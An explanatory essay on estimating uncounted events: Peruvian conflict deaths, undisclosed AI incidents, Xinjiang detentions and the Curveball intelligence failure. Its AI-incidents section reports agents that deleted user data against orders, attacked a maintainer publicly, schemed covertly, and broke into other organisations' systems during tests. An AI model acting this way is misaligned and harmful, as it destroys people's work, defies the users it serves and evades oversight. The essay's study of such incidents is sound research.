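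The overlap between the two sources is a better test of an estimate than its closeness to the number of known victims, because nobody knows how many victims are still unidentified. The commission listed 9,336 victims of the Shining Path, the survey listed 12,442, and 4,091 were on both lists. The two-list formula therefore gives about 28,400, which is much closer to the commission's estimate than to Rendón's.

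This is only a rough check. The result would be too high if families who had spoken to the commission were less likely to answer the survey, or if the analysts had missed many matches. But they would need to have missed about 2,200 matches to bring the result down to 18,341. Differences between regions in how many deaths were recorded would probably make the result too low.

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, reanalysed the deaths with seven lists and a more flexible model. They got a conservative total of 58,234 (95% interval 56,741 to 61,289) and a more liberal one of 65,958 (61,462 to 75,387). The two intervals do not overlap, so the choice of model mattered more than the uncertainty either interval measured. They lowered the commission's total but supported its most disputed finding, that the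 Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces.

*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) used another method, which at first gave an infinite number of deaths, as the two-list formula does when the lists have nobody in common. After the researchers imposed a lower bound of 4% in the calculation, the total was 69,970. This is very close to the commission's figure, but it comes from the commission's data, so any errors in the lists would affect both. Rendón's 48,000 looks too low, but the evidence does not clearly favour 69,000 over a total nearer 60,000.

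## Counting AI incidents that developers have not disclosed

Anyone trying to count AI incidents faces much the same problem as Peru's truth commission did. Several organisations keep lists, but every list leaves out some incidents, and an unknown number are on no list. Here, an *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a harmful unauthorised action, though most of the lists define it differently.

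### The public lists

Sean McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which ones describe new incidents. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) calls the database a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. As of 21 September 2026, the newest entry on its front page was number 1697, so it held roughly that many incidents. That entry concerned a Californian police officer who had used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

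The database has been growing faster. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton's spring roundup gave 109 for the previous three months, the winter one gave 108, and the autumn 2025 one gave 101. The roundups count incidents by when editors added them, not when they happened, so the increase may partly reflect a busier editorial team.

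The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,051 entries in mid-November 2026. Software scans the news and classifies each event. The monitor counts hazards (events that could lead to harm) as well as incidents. On 14 November it added entries that are not AI incidents in the sense used here: UN talks on autonomous weapons, Chinese AI projects' dependence on Nvidia chips, and a robot start-up that couldn't pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a home.

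The OECD's monitor can also undercount. In August 2026 it added a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, for the more than 300 incidents that a British project had logged in July.

The third well-known list, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses language models to classify the reports by cause, type and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). This helps people search the reports, but agreement between the two lists is not independent confirmation. The classifications are also uncertain. When two experts rated the severity of ten incidents, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

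A much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers only AI agents, which can act for a user by running code or sending email. It has 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something deceptive.

Incident lists based on news reports have the same gaps as the news. Journalists are more likely to cover an incident if someone died or if it makes a good human-interest story. They seldom write about a coding agent that deleted a user's files, unless the user is famous.

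### The missing denominator

Even a complete count would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because people use them more every year. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter. Booth reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 50% more incidents each year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody outside the companies knows how much use grew over the same period.

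Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers self-driving cars the main exception. American regulators require companies to report crashes and can find out how many miles the cars drove, so they can calculate crashes per million miles. For most other uses of AI, they have no figure comparable to miles driven. Nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, for example, but employers do not have to say how many hiring decisions AI influenced.

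It is sometimes unclear which denominator to use for an incident rate. In a hospital, it could be the number of outputs from an AI system, decisions in which a doctor saw its advice, or patient visits during which it was running. A single visit can produce hundreds of outputs, so ten injuries could be a very low rate per output but a fairly high rate per visit.

The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That denominator measures how much journalists write about AI rather than how much people use it.

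### Incidents that users post on X

Some incidents that never make the news are described on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to count them. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not want. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

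They worked in four steps:

1. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with either scheming or an alarmed reaction. The posts also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with the subject. Its instructions were to keep doubtful ones, and it kept 183,420.
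3. A better model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post showed clear evidence of bad behaviour and that an ordinary error was a less likely explanation. It gave 895 posts at least a 5.
4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Claude gave 516 of the 698 incidents a 5, the lowest passing score. It gave 152 a 6, 29 a 7 and one an 8. With a threshold of 6, the study would have found 182 incidents.

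In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Other agents had deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of student work, or wiped a user's entire drive after being told to clear a cache.

It is often unclear whether these agents were scheming or had misunderstood their instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in interpreting their data. The distinction matters less for a count of AI incidents, because wiping a drive is a harmful unauthorised action either way. But some of the 698 cases would not belong in such a count. In one, Gemini wrongly assumed that a user was testing it, which apparently did no harm.

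### How reliable the scores are

To check the scoring, two human experts and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. On a scale like the one MIT used, the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers chose it.

This doesn't mean that Claude was a better judge than the humans. The joint score was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and an average is easier to agree with because it is less erratic than either expert's own scores. The researchers also picked the best of nine models using the same 52 posts on which they reported its performance, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new posts.

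A test with 52 posts also cannot detect a low rate of false positives, the error that matters most here. Claude passed only about one in 200 of the posts it read. If it had wrongly passed one in 500, that would have produced about 370 false reports, or 41% of the 895. The researchers chose the test posts to include plenty of good examples, so the test measures whether Claude recognises a real case better than it measures how often Claude wrongly passes an ordinary post.

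A fake post could also fool both Claude and the experts, since they saw only the post and its images, and anyone can edit a screenshot. A link to a shared conversation is much harder to fake, but such links are usually available for chatbots and not for the coding agents behind many of the worst cases. Claude was told to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, which should remove the crude fakes.

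### The rise from 65 to 319

Between the first and last months of the study, the number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,400, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents is far too large to be chance, and more discussion of AI on X cannot explain most of it.

However, the number of incidents that reach such a study depends on three things:

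incidents found = use of AI × incidents per use × share that users post with good evidence

Suppose people used agents three times as much in March as in October, and the share of incidents they posted rose by 60%. The study would then have found 4.8 times as many incidents, even if agents behaved no worse. Both changes are plausible, because several popular agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, a free agent that many people gave access to their email and files.

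The comparison with screened posts does not solve this problem, because those posts include vague worries and complaints about chatbots as well as reports from people using agents. If agent use grew much faster than general discussion of AI, incidents would grow faster than screened posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish worse behaviour from growing use or changes in reporting.

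One famous case can also change what people post. An OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails while ignoring her orders to stop, and 112 of the 895 posts were about this event. The researchers counted it as a single incident, but reading about it may have made other users more likely to post their own mishaps, and merging duplicates does not correct for that.

Later figures do not show a steady rise. The project, which continues as the Loss of Control Observatory with British government funding, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. That puts the June count somewhere above 150, compared with 319 in the month to mid-March. The July figure made headlines as a surge, but if the method stayed the same, it was probably close to the level of four months earlier.

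People who post on X also include unusually many programmers and AI enthusiasts. The study will therefore find coding accidents more easily than bad medical advice, and it will miss most of what happens inside companies that forbid staff to share their work. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and probably much higher.

### How hidden incidents came out in 2026

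In 2026, several AI systems broke into real organisations' computers without permission during testing. The timeline of these incidents shows how long such a break-in can stay hidden and who reveals it.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) says that the company found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, OpenAI did not know about the incident, so it was not withholding it. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, or had kept quiet, the public might never have heard of it.

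Anthropic's cases took much longer to come out. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026), so the public learned of the earliest test three to four months after it happened. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's, which may well have led Anthropic to look harder at its own tests. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

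Government testers are a third source of disclosures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses cases from the UK AI Security Institute as well as the two above. All three disclosed their cases within a few weeks of each other, but the incidents themselves were spread over a longer period. A chart of incidents by date of announcement would therefore show a sudden increase in July.

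The unit of counting can also be arbitrary. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. Most lists would count this as one incident, the same as a single agent deleting one person's emails.

### Why recent months look quiet

Because disclosure takes time, the most recent months in any list look safer than they were. In an invented example, ten incidents happen every month. Companies or victims disclose 20% of them by the end of the same month, 50% by the end of the next, 80% by the end of the third and all of them by the end of the fourth. At the end of July, the public record looks like this:

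| | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disclosed by the end of July | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

An analyst who knows the usual reporting delays can correct recent incident counts for them, as Mediazona and Meduza did for late death registrations in Russia. If only 20% of July's incidents would normally have been reported by now, the two reported so far imply a total of 2 ÷ 0.20, or ten. Without this correction, incidents would appear to have fallen by 80% since April.

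The correction works only for incidents that someone eventually discloses. If companies kept another ten incidents secret every month forever, the table and the delays would be the same, and the analyst would still estimate ten a month when the true number was twenty. Data on disclosure delays therefore can't be used to estimate the share of incidents that nobody ever discloses.

Disclosure delays for recent incidents also look shorter than they are, because incidents with long delays are not yet in the data. By mid-November 2026, the longest possible delay for a known incident from July was about four months, and a July incident that comes out in 2028 would still be missing. An analyst should therefore estimate delays from older incidents, but there are hardly any, because few agents in 2024 could have broken into another company's computers.

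Incidents that harm someone outside the developer are probably the easiest to learn about. If an agent deletes data or gets around a safeguard inside its developer's network, outsiders learn of it only if the company or an employee reveals it.

### Capture-recapture with incident lists

The existing lists of AI incidents are poorly suited to capture-recapture, which would otherwise be a natural way to estimate how many incidents are on no list. The MIT tracker is the extreme case because it classifies incidents taken from the AI Incident Database. If it had classified all of the database's roughly 1,700 incidents, the overlap would also be 1,700, and the formula would estimate a total of 1,700 × 1,700 ÷ 1,700, or 1,700. This would suggest that the lists had missed no incidents, but only because one list is a copy of the other.

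The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor select incidents separately, but both draw on the news. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 incidents have happened and journalists have written about 100 of them. One list includes 60 of those 100, the other includes 70, and 42 are on both. The formula gives an estimate of 60 × 70 ÷ 42, or 100, which is the number of incidents in the news but only a tenth of the true total.

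Adding more lists based on the news would not help, since the other 900 incidents have no chance of being on any of them, like deaths in a village where nobody survived to report them. An incident that a developer keeps to itself likewise has no chance of being on any public list.

A list from X and a list from the news are less alike, so their overlap would be more informative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their incidents. Suppose it had 40 comparable incidents from the same five months, and 20 of them were among the 698. The formula would give 698 × 40 ÷ 20, or about 1,400. With only five matches, it would give about 5,600, so the estimate would depend on a handful of cases.

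The estimate would probably also be too low. Journalists look for stories on X, so the two lists are not independent, and neither list would include incidents that witnesses had to keep confidential.

Matching the incidents would also be difficult. Researchers can match records of war victims by name, but many people who post about AI write only that a certain agent deleted someone's files. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged duplicates automatically, their program combined six separate cases of Claude deleting data into one, and the researchers had to separate them again. A researcher who wrongly matches different incidents overestimates the overlap and therefore underestimates the total.

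Without a second list, it is hard to estimate how many incidents are missing from X by counting the posts about each known one. Going by the study's figures, at least 644 of the 698 incidents (92%) had a single post, which would ordinarily suggest that many others were never posted. But often the only person who saw an agent misbehave was its user, so nobody else could post about it independently. And when an incident did have many posts, most of the people posting had read about it rather than witnessed it.

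The lists also have to cover the same kind of event. One includes a policeman's misuse of licence-plate readers, another includes UN talks, and a third is about scheming. Before applying the formula, a researcher would have to choose one definition and recheck every list against it. This would be worth doing for a narrow category, such as agents that deleted data without permission. The result would estimate how many incidents could have become public and give a lower bound on the total.

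### Learning what share of incidents people report

Medical researchers have a better way to estimate unreported cases. Doctors in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a central office, but most do not. Researchers have therefore closely studied particular groups of patients, for example by reading all of a hospital ward's records, and checked how many of the side effects they found had been reported.

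Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, so the trace rate was about 6% and each report stood for about 17 cases. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% went unreported, so a report could stand for about six to 50 cases.

Serious side effects were not always much better reported. In some studies of general practice, 80% of serious side effects went unreported, compared with 95% of all side effects. In several hospital studies, about 95% of the serious ones went unreported. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the worst cases will be reported.

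Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their posts to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report side effects themselves. Programmers who post screenshots have little in common with doctors who fill in forms, and there is no reason to expect them to report the same share of incidents, so the medical trace rate can only show how large a correction can be. If 6% of incidents reached X, the 698 found there would imply a total of about 11,600, and the middle half of the medical studies would give a range from about 3,900 to 35,000.

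The medical method, however, would work for AI if someone found every incident in a limited setting and then checked how many had become public. In an invented example, an inspector draws a random sample of 100,000 agent sessions from a developer's records for one month and finds 20 incidents. If the developer ran 50 million sessions that month, there were about 10,000 incidents in all. If 50 of them appeared on X, the trace rate was 0.5%.

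Such an inspector would need the developer's records, which the developer might refuse to provide. A large customer could do a smaller version of the inspection without the developer's permission if it logs what its own agents do. A bank with 5,000 programmers, for example, could search those logs for deleted files and ignored instructions, then count how many of these incidents had reached any public list. This would give a trace rate for banks, which would probably be very low because banks discourage staff from posting screenshots.

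A developer may also have no incident count to disclose. McGregor points out that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, so companies have a reason not to make one. Many collect user complaints and bug reports instead, but may never have identified which ones describe incidents.

### Reporting duties

Laws that require companies to report incidents can supply some of the missing information. Wei and Heim (2026) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted such laws for general-purpose AI. The table lists the main reporting duties in force or due to take effect, including New York's law and the older American rule for automated vehicles, which are not on their list.

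| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Illegal content on AI services | In force since August 2023 |
| EU | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
| California | Critical safety incidents at frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
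| New York | Safety incidents at frontier developers | Due in January 2027 |
| United States | Crashes of automated vehicles | In force |

The EU had planned to start the duty for high-risk systems in August 2026, and Santoro's article still gives that date. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for these systems. China's duty is of little use here because it covers illegal content rather than harm caused by AI systems.

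Only the reporting rule for automated vehicles already allows a proper calculation of the trace rate. A researcher could take every crash that companies reported to the government in one year and calculate the share that appears in the AI Incident Database. That share would be the database's trace rate for crashes. It would be a poor guide to other incidents, such as an AI system deleting a company's data, because crashes happen on public roads.

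California's SB 53 looks like the most useful law for counting frontier developers' undisclosed incidents. From 2027 it requires the state to publish an anonymised annual summary of developers' incident reports. If the summary covered 12 incidents and outsiders had known about only five, at most 42% of such incidents had become public without the law. The share could be lower, because companies may have missed some incidents or failed to report them.

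McGregor notes that the EU and California require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Most of the 698 incidents on X would not qualify, and even an attack on another company might not, depending on how much harm it did. The trace rate for critical incidents could not be used for ordinary ones, because ordinary ones probably attract less attention.

Lawmakers could get more incident reports by reducing penalties for companies. Wei and Heim point out that a system meant for learning from mistakes works badly if people expect a fine for reporting. American pilots can report their own errors in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. A similar scheme for AI staff could bring in reports of many incidents that companies are not legally required to disclose, including *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not. Because reporting would be voluntary,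 someone would still have to work out what share of incidents the reports covered.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of incident and prepare for federal reporting. McGregor expects a political fight over the definitions and thresholds, and suggests that governments start with security incidents, which companies are already used to reporting. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the organisations in Anthropic's tests would fit that category, but an agent wiping its own user's files probably would not.

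## Combining sources that disagree

Agreement among several sources is weaker evidence when they could all contain the same error. *Triangulation* means estimating one hidden quantity from several sources whose errors have different causes, and it fails when the causes turn out to be the same.

### What agreement is worth

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update her view of a claim, an analyst multiplies its odds by this ratio:

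new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a country has a secret weapons plant. She then receives a report that the plant exists, and judges that such a report is three times as likely if the plant exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. With three independent reports of this quality, the odds are 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 4, which is about 87%.

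If all three reports repeat one informant, she should stay at 43%. Once he had spoken, the second and third reports would have arrived whether or not he was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

An analyst often can't tell whether one source copied another. Suppose an independent source would report a plant 60% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't, and there is an even chance that the second source copied the first. Once the first source has reported the plant, the second has an 80% chance of also reporting it if it exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so the second report's likelihood ratio is about 1.3 instead of 3. If the analyst initially thought the plant had a 20% chance of existing, the two reports raise her estimate to 50%, compared with 69% if she knew they were independent. In this case, an even chance of copying removes most of the second report's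 value.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. If every estimate contains an error that it shares with the others and a random error of its own, then:

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + random error² ÷ number of estimates)

If estimates have a shared error of 20% and a random error of 30%, a single estimate is typically off by 36%. The average of 16 estimates is off by 21%, and the average of 100 by 20%. An analyst who looked only at the scatter of the 100 estimates would think their average was accurate to about 3%, because the shared error does not affect the scatter.

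Someone with 16 such estimates would therefore gain little from another 84. Adding a single estimate made by an unrelated method, even one with an error of 36%, would cut her error from 21% to about 18% if she weighted it suitably.

### Detention in Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese government detained large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, but it has never published the number. In August 2018 its representatives told a UN committee that there was "no such thing as re-education centers", yet by October Xinjiang had passed a law that covered them. Beijing now calls them vocational training centres for people influenced by extremism, and *Secret police files on China's repression in Xinjiang* (2022) reports its claim that the "students" are free to move around. But a classified Chinese directive from November 2017 requires measures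 to prevent escapes and a stay of at least a year, according to *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (Zenz, 2019).

Most people outside China heard the figure of one million from the UN committee, which said it had received many credible reports. Newspapers repeated it, and within about a week the US State Department spoke of numbers possibly in the millions, but these were not separate sources. *UN panel says millions of Chinese Uyghurs living in 'massive internment camp'* notes that the committee member's numbers appeared to come from Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), an advocacy group that had sent the committee a submission. Quartz's *More than 1 million Muslims are detained in China* (2019) traced them to the same group.

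Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Massive Numbers of Uyghurs & Other Ethnic Minorities Forced into Re-education Programs* (2018) bases its figures on the accounts of eight Uyghurs, each from a different village in Kashgar prefecture. They estimated what share of their village the authorities had sent to camps between mid-2017 and mid-2018. Their answers ranged from 8% to 20% and averaged 12.8%. The organisation rounded the average down to 10%, which gave 660,000 people in the southern countryside, and then applied 10% to all 11.3 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang to get 1.1 million. None of the eight lived in a town or in the north, and the organisation urged caution about this last step. People who agree to speak to a human rights organisation may also come from harder-hit villages.

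The other early estimate started from a table of detainee numbers that someone in the Chinese security services had reportedly leaked to Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile broadcaster in Turkey. It listed about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties in the spring of 2018 and left out several large cities. Batke's *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?* describes how Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, filled the gaps. He took 27 counties where nearly everyone belonged to a minority, calculated that 12.3% of their adults were in camps, and rounded this down to 10%. For areas with a Han Chinese majority, he assumed 5%. The total was 1.06 million, which he called a speculative upper limit.

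The figures in Batke's account are inconsistent. She gives 693,273 detainees among 4.45 million adults, which is 15.6%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong. Rounding down to 10% made the error matter less, but the whole estimate also depends on the leaked table being genuine.

The two estimates had different origins, so their agreement is some evidence for the 10% figure, but weaker evidence than it seems. Zenz published first, and his 10% may have influenced CHRD's decision to round down to the same figure. CHRD also meant 10% of everyone in a village, including children, while Zenz meant 10% of adults. If 70% of villagers are adults and the authorities detained only adults, CHRD's rate is equivalent to about 14% of adults.

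### Food, villages and floor space

Later estimates used other indirect evidence. In 2018 the regional government budgeted 1.59 billion yuan for food in the vocational centres of its minority areas. Zenz divided this by the cost of feeding one person for a year. At the Chinese army's allowance of 11 yuan a day, the money would feed about 395,000 people. At 4.5 yuan, it would feed just under a million.

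The budget is independent of the villagers' accounts and the leaked table, but an analyst who already believed there were a million detainees could reach that number by assuming cheap enough meals. The budget is more useful for setting a lower bound. If officials spent the whole sum and fed detainees no better than soldiers, the centres held at least 395,000 people on average during the year. People in detention centres and prisons would be additional.

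Zenz also obtained local government spreadsheets that recorded who was in custody. In six villages in Yarkand county, the authorities had detained or imprisoned 511 of 3,249 adults, or 15.7%. The share ranged from 8.5% to 28.4% by village. He therefore assumed that up to 16% of adults were in camps or detention centres in areas where Turkic peoples made up at least 40% of the population, and at least 10% elsewhere. His new upper limit was 1.6 million people at one time, or 1.8 million including the 177,000 he assumed the authorities had already released.

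He checked the estimate of 1.6 million against the number of facilities. With 1,300 to 1,400 facilities, each would need to hold about 1,200 people, which he found realistic. But he had derived the number of facilities largely by assuming one for every county and township, so the check shows only that 1.6 million was possible. He also acknowledged that he had no data on detention rates in towns.

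Satellite images can also be used to estimate how many people are detained, but converting floor space into a number of people is very uncertain. Architects who studied one large camp, Dabancheng, for the BBC put its capacity at 11,000 if everyone had a separate room and 130,000 if people slept in dormitories. BuzzFeed News' *China Can Lock Up A Million Muslims In Xinjiang At Once* (2021) instead used China's building standards, which allow 5 to 7 square metres of cell per person. Its reporters measured 347 compounds that the government had built or enlarged since 2016 and calculated that they had space for 1,014,883 people.

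That figure measures capacity rather than the number of people held. The count omits more than 100 older prisons and detention centres and does not account for overcrowding. In one camp, cells meant for four people held as many as ten. But some cells may have been empty by April 2021, when the count ended, and others presumably held ordinary criminals. The reporters also used documents and testimony to find the compounds, so their work was not fully independent of other evidence about the camps.

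The table separates the estimates by what they measure.

| Estimate | Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Human Rights Defenders | Eight villagers | Uyghurs sent to camps by June 2018 | 1.1 million |
| Zenz, first estimate | Leaked table for 68 counties | People in camps at one time, 2018 | Up to 1.06 million |
| Zenz, food budget | Regional budget | Average number in vocational centres, 2018 | 395,000 to just under 1 million |
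| Zenz, second estimate | Village spreadsheets | People in camps or detention centres at one time, 2019 | 812,000 to 1.6 million |
| Zenz, second estimate | The same, plus releases | People ever in them since 2017 | 900,000 to 1.8 million |
| BuzzFeed News | Floor space in 347 compounds | Places, April 2021 | 1.01 million |

Three of the six rows list "about a million", but one is the number of people ever detained, one is the number detained at one time, and one is the number of places for detainees. All three figures could be right, or the number detained at one time could be 600,000 without changing the other two.

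### The police files

In 2022, police records from two Xinjiang counties, copied by an anonymous hacker, made a partial check possible. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) analysed spreadsheets covering about 286,000 people, nearly the whole population of Konasheher county in Kashgar. Between 12.3% and 12.7% of the county's minority adults were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which helped examine the files, puts this at about 23,000 people.

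The files seem very unlikely to be forged, although Zenz concedes that someone could forge such documents to discredit research on Xinjiang. The files include more than 5,000 photographs of people whom the police had taken in, and some of the names and identity numbers match people whom relatives had already reported missing.

The files suggest that the eight villagers' average was too high for the whole county. The 23,000 detainees were about 8% of all its inhabitants, compared with the villagers' 12.8% and CHRD's rounded 10%. The actual gap is larger, because the 8% includes prisoners and the villagers were talking about camps. But Konasheher is only one county, and detention rates in Yarkand differed more than threefold between villages.

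Writing in ChinaFile, Zenz said that the county's rate accorded with his 2019 range of 7.7% to 15.4% of minority adults. The match is weaker than it looks, because his range excluded prisons and included people already released. According to the Xinjiang Victims Database, which records individual cases, courts sentenced more than 10,000 Uyghurs from Konasheher in 2017 alone (shahit.biz, 2024). If all of them were among the 23,000, about 13,000 people were in camps and detention centres, or around 7% of adults. That is below the 10% that Zenz assumed in 2018 and less than half of the 16% he used for his later upper limit.

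The division between camps and prisons is not always clear, however. One young mother in the files received a 16-year sentence in December 2017 and still appeared on a camp's list the following spring.

Zenz puts the number of Turkic adults in Xinjiang at about 10.5 million. If the Konasheher rate applied to all of them, about 1.3 million people would have been in some form of custody in 2018. If it applied only to the mainly Uyghur south and the rate elsewhere was half as high, the total would be about 1 million. Based on the files, a total of around a million looks reasonable for camps, detention centres and prisons together, but a figure in the hundreds of thousands is more plausible for the camps alone.

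A June 2018 speech by China's minister of public security, also in the cache, is weaker evidence of the total. The minister said that two million people were influenced by separatist and pan-Turkist ideas and more than two million in the south by religious extremism, but he never said how many were in custody. He mentioned "excess detentions" four times, which suggests that there were more detainees than places in mid-2018. BuzzFeed News measured the space nearly three years later, after much more building.

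### Objections and replies

Chinese officials have called the estimates defamatory and a "groundless lie" but have published no count of their own. They and their defenders have also correctly pointed out that one estimate came from eight interviews. Those interviews alone would not justify much confidence in a figure of a million, but the objection does not apply to the county table, the budget, the compounds or the police files.

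Criticism of a higher figure was better founded. In May 2019 the US Defense Department said that China might be holding as many as three million people. Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, asked how many young adults there could be among some ten million Uyghurs. Zenz replied that three million would be 29% of all Turkic adults, which was possible in theory. But he too thought the figure sensationalist without new evidence, and told Quartz that it probably combined people in camps with people who attended part-time classes and slept at home. CHRD's estimates support this explanation, since 1.1 million in camps and 2.2 million in classes add up to 3.3 million.

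Zenz also accepts that China is probably right to deny that the vocational centres alone held a million people, but he considers the denial misleading because the centres were only one of up to eight kinds of facility. The journalists' separate checks on the files matter because Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, and because he produced both the 2018 and 2019 estimates and the main analysis of the files used to test them.

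### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and probably had chemical weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no mobile factories, no substantial stockpiles and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme. These findings are an unusually good check on the agencies' estimate, because the investigators had free access to the sites and could question Iraqi officials.

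The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, then examined how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* found that virtually all the information on mobile biological factories came from Curveball, the defector who had invented his story in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed reports to the US Defense Department, which did not check him properly. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed.

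Curveball's story also changed as it was passed on. Five German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans of this. The October 2002 estimate still used his story, as did Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both main official American investigations found that Powell's claim about biological weapons rested mainly on Curveball.

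To the public, the evidence seemed to come from several people. President Bush said in January 2003 that the United States knew of the mobile factories from three Iraqi defectors. By the arithmetic used in the weapons plant example, three such witnesses would raise a 20% probability to 87%, and one would raise it to 43%. A witness who makes things up would leave it at 20%. The agencies also used a second source whom they had already found to be a fabricator. His reports were still circulating because nobody had a system for recalling them, and they too ended up in the estimate and in Powell's speech.

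Some apparent confirmations confirmed nothing. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* describes a meeting at which a CIA analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. A colleague replied that Curveball had found them there too. Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* cites a December 2002 message in which the executive assistant to the deputy director of central intelligence wrote that contractors had replicated the design of the mobile factories and that it worked. Aftergood's *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (2006) reports that Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built anything and that the contractors had apparently only made drawings.

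The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* notes that Curveball's reporting influenced assessments even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. Analysts who were sure that Iraq had biological weapons found it easier to believe that it had chemical ones. As a result, two assessments that should have been checks on each other shared an error.

### Reading other evidence in the light of a belief

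Satellite photographs could have exposed Curveball. He had described trucks driving in and out of a building at one site, but the photographs showed a wall across their route. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

For chemical weapons, analysts relied heavily on photographs of tanker trucks at suspected sites. They took the trucks for decontamination vehicles, but the trucks also had ordinary uses. Analysts thought activity at these sites had increased in 2002, but American satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often. If a satellite photographs a site twice as often, it will record about twice as many truck visits even if activity there has not changed.

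The aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy are the clearest case of evidence being allowed to count in only one direction. Most agencies believed that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. Iraq said that they were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story. It was reasonable to ignore the statement, because Iraq would have made it in either case, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and such a match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets.

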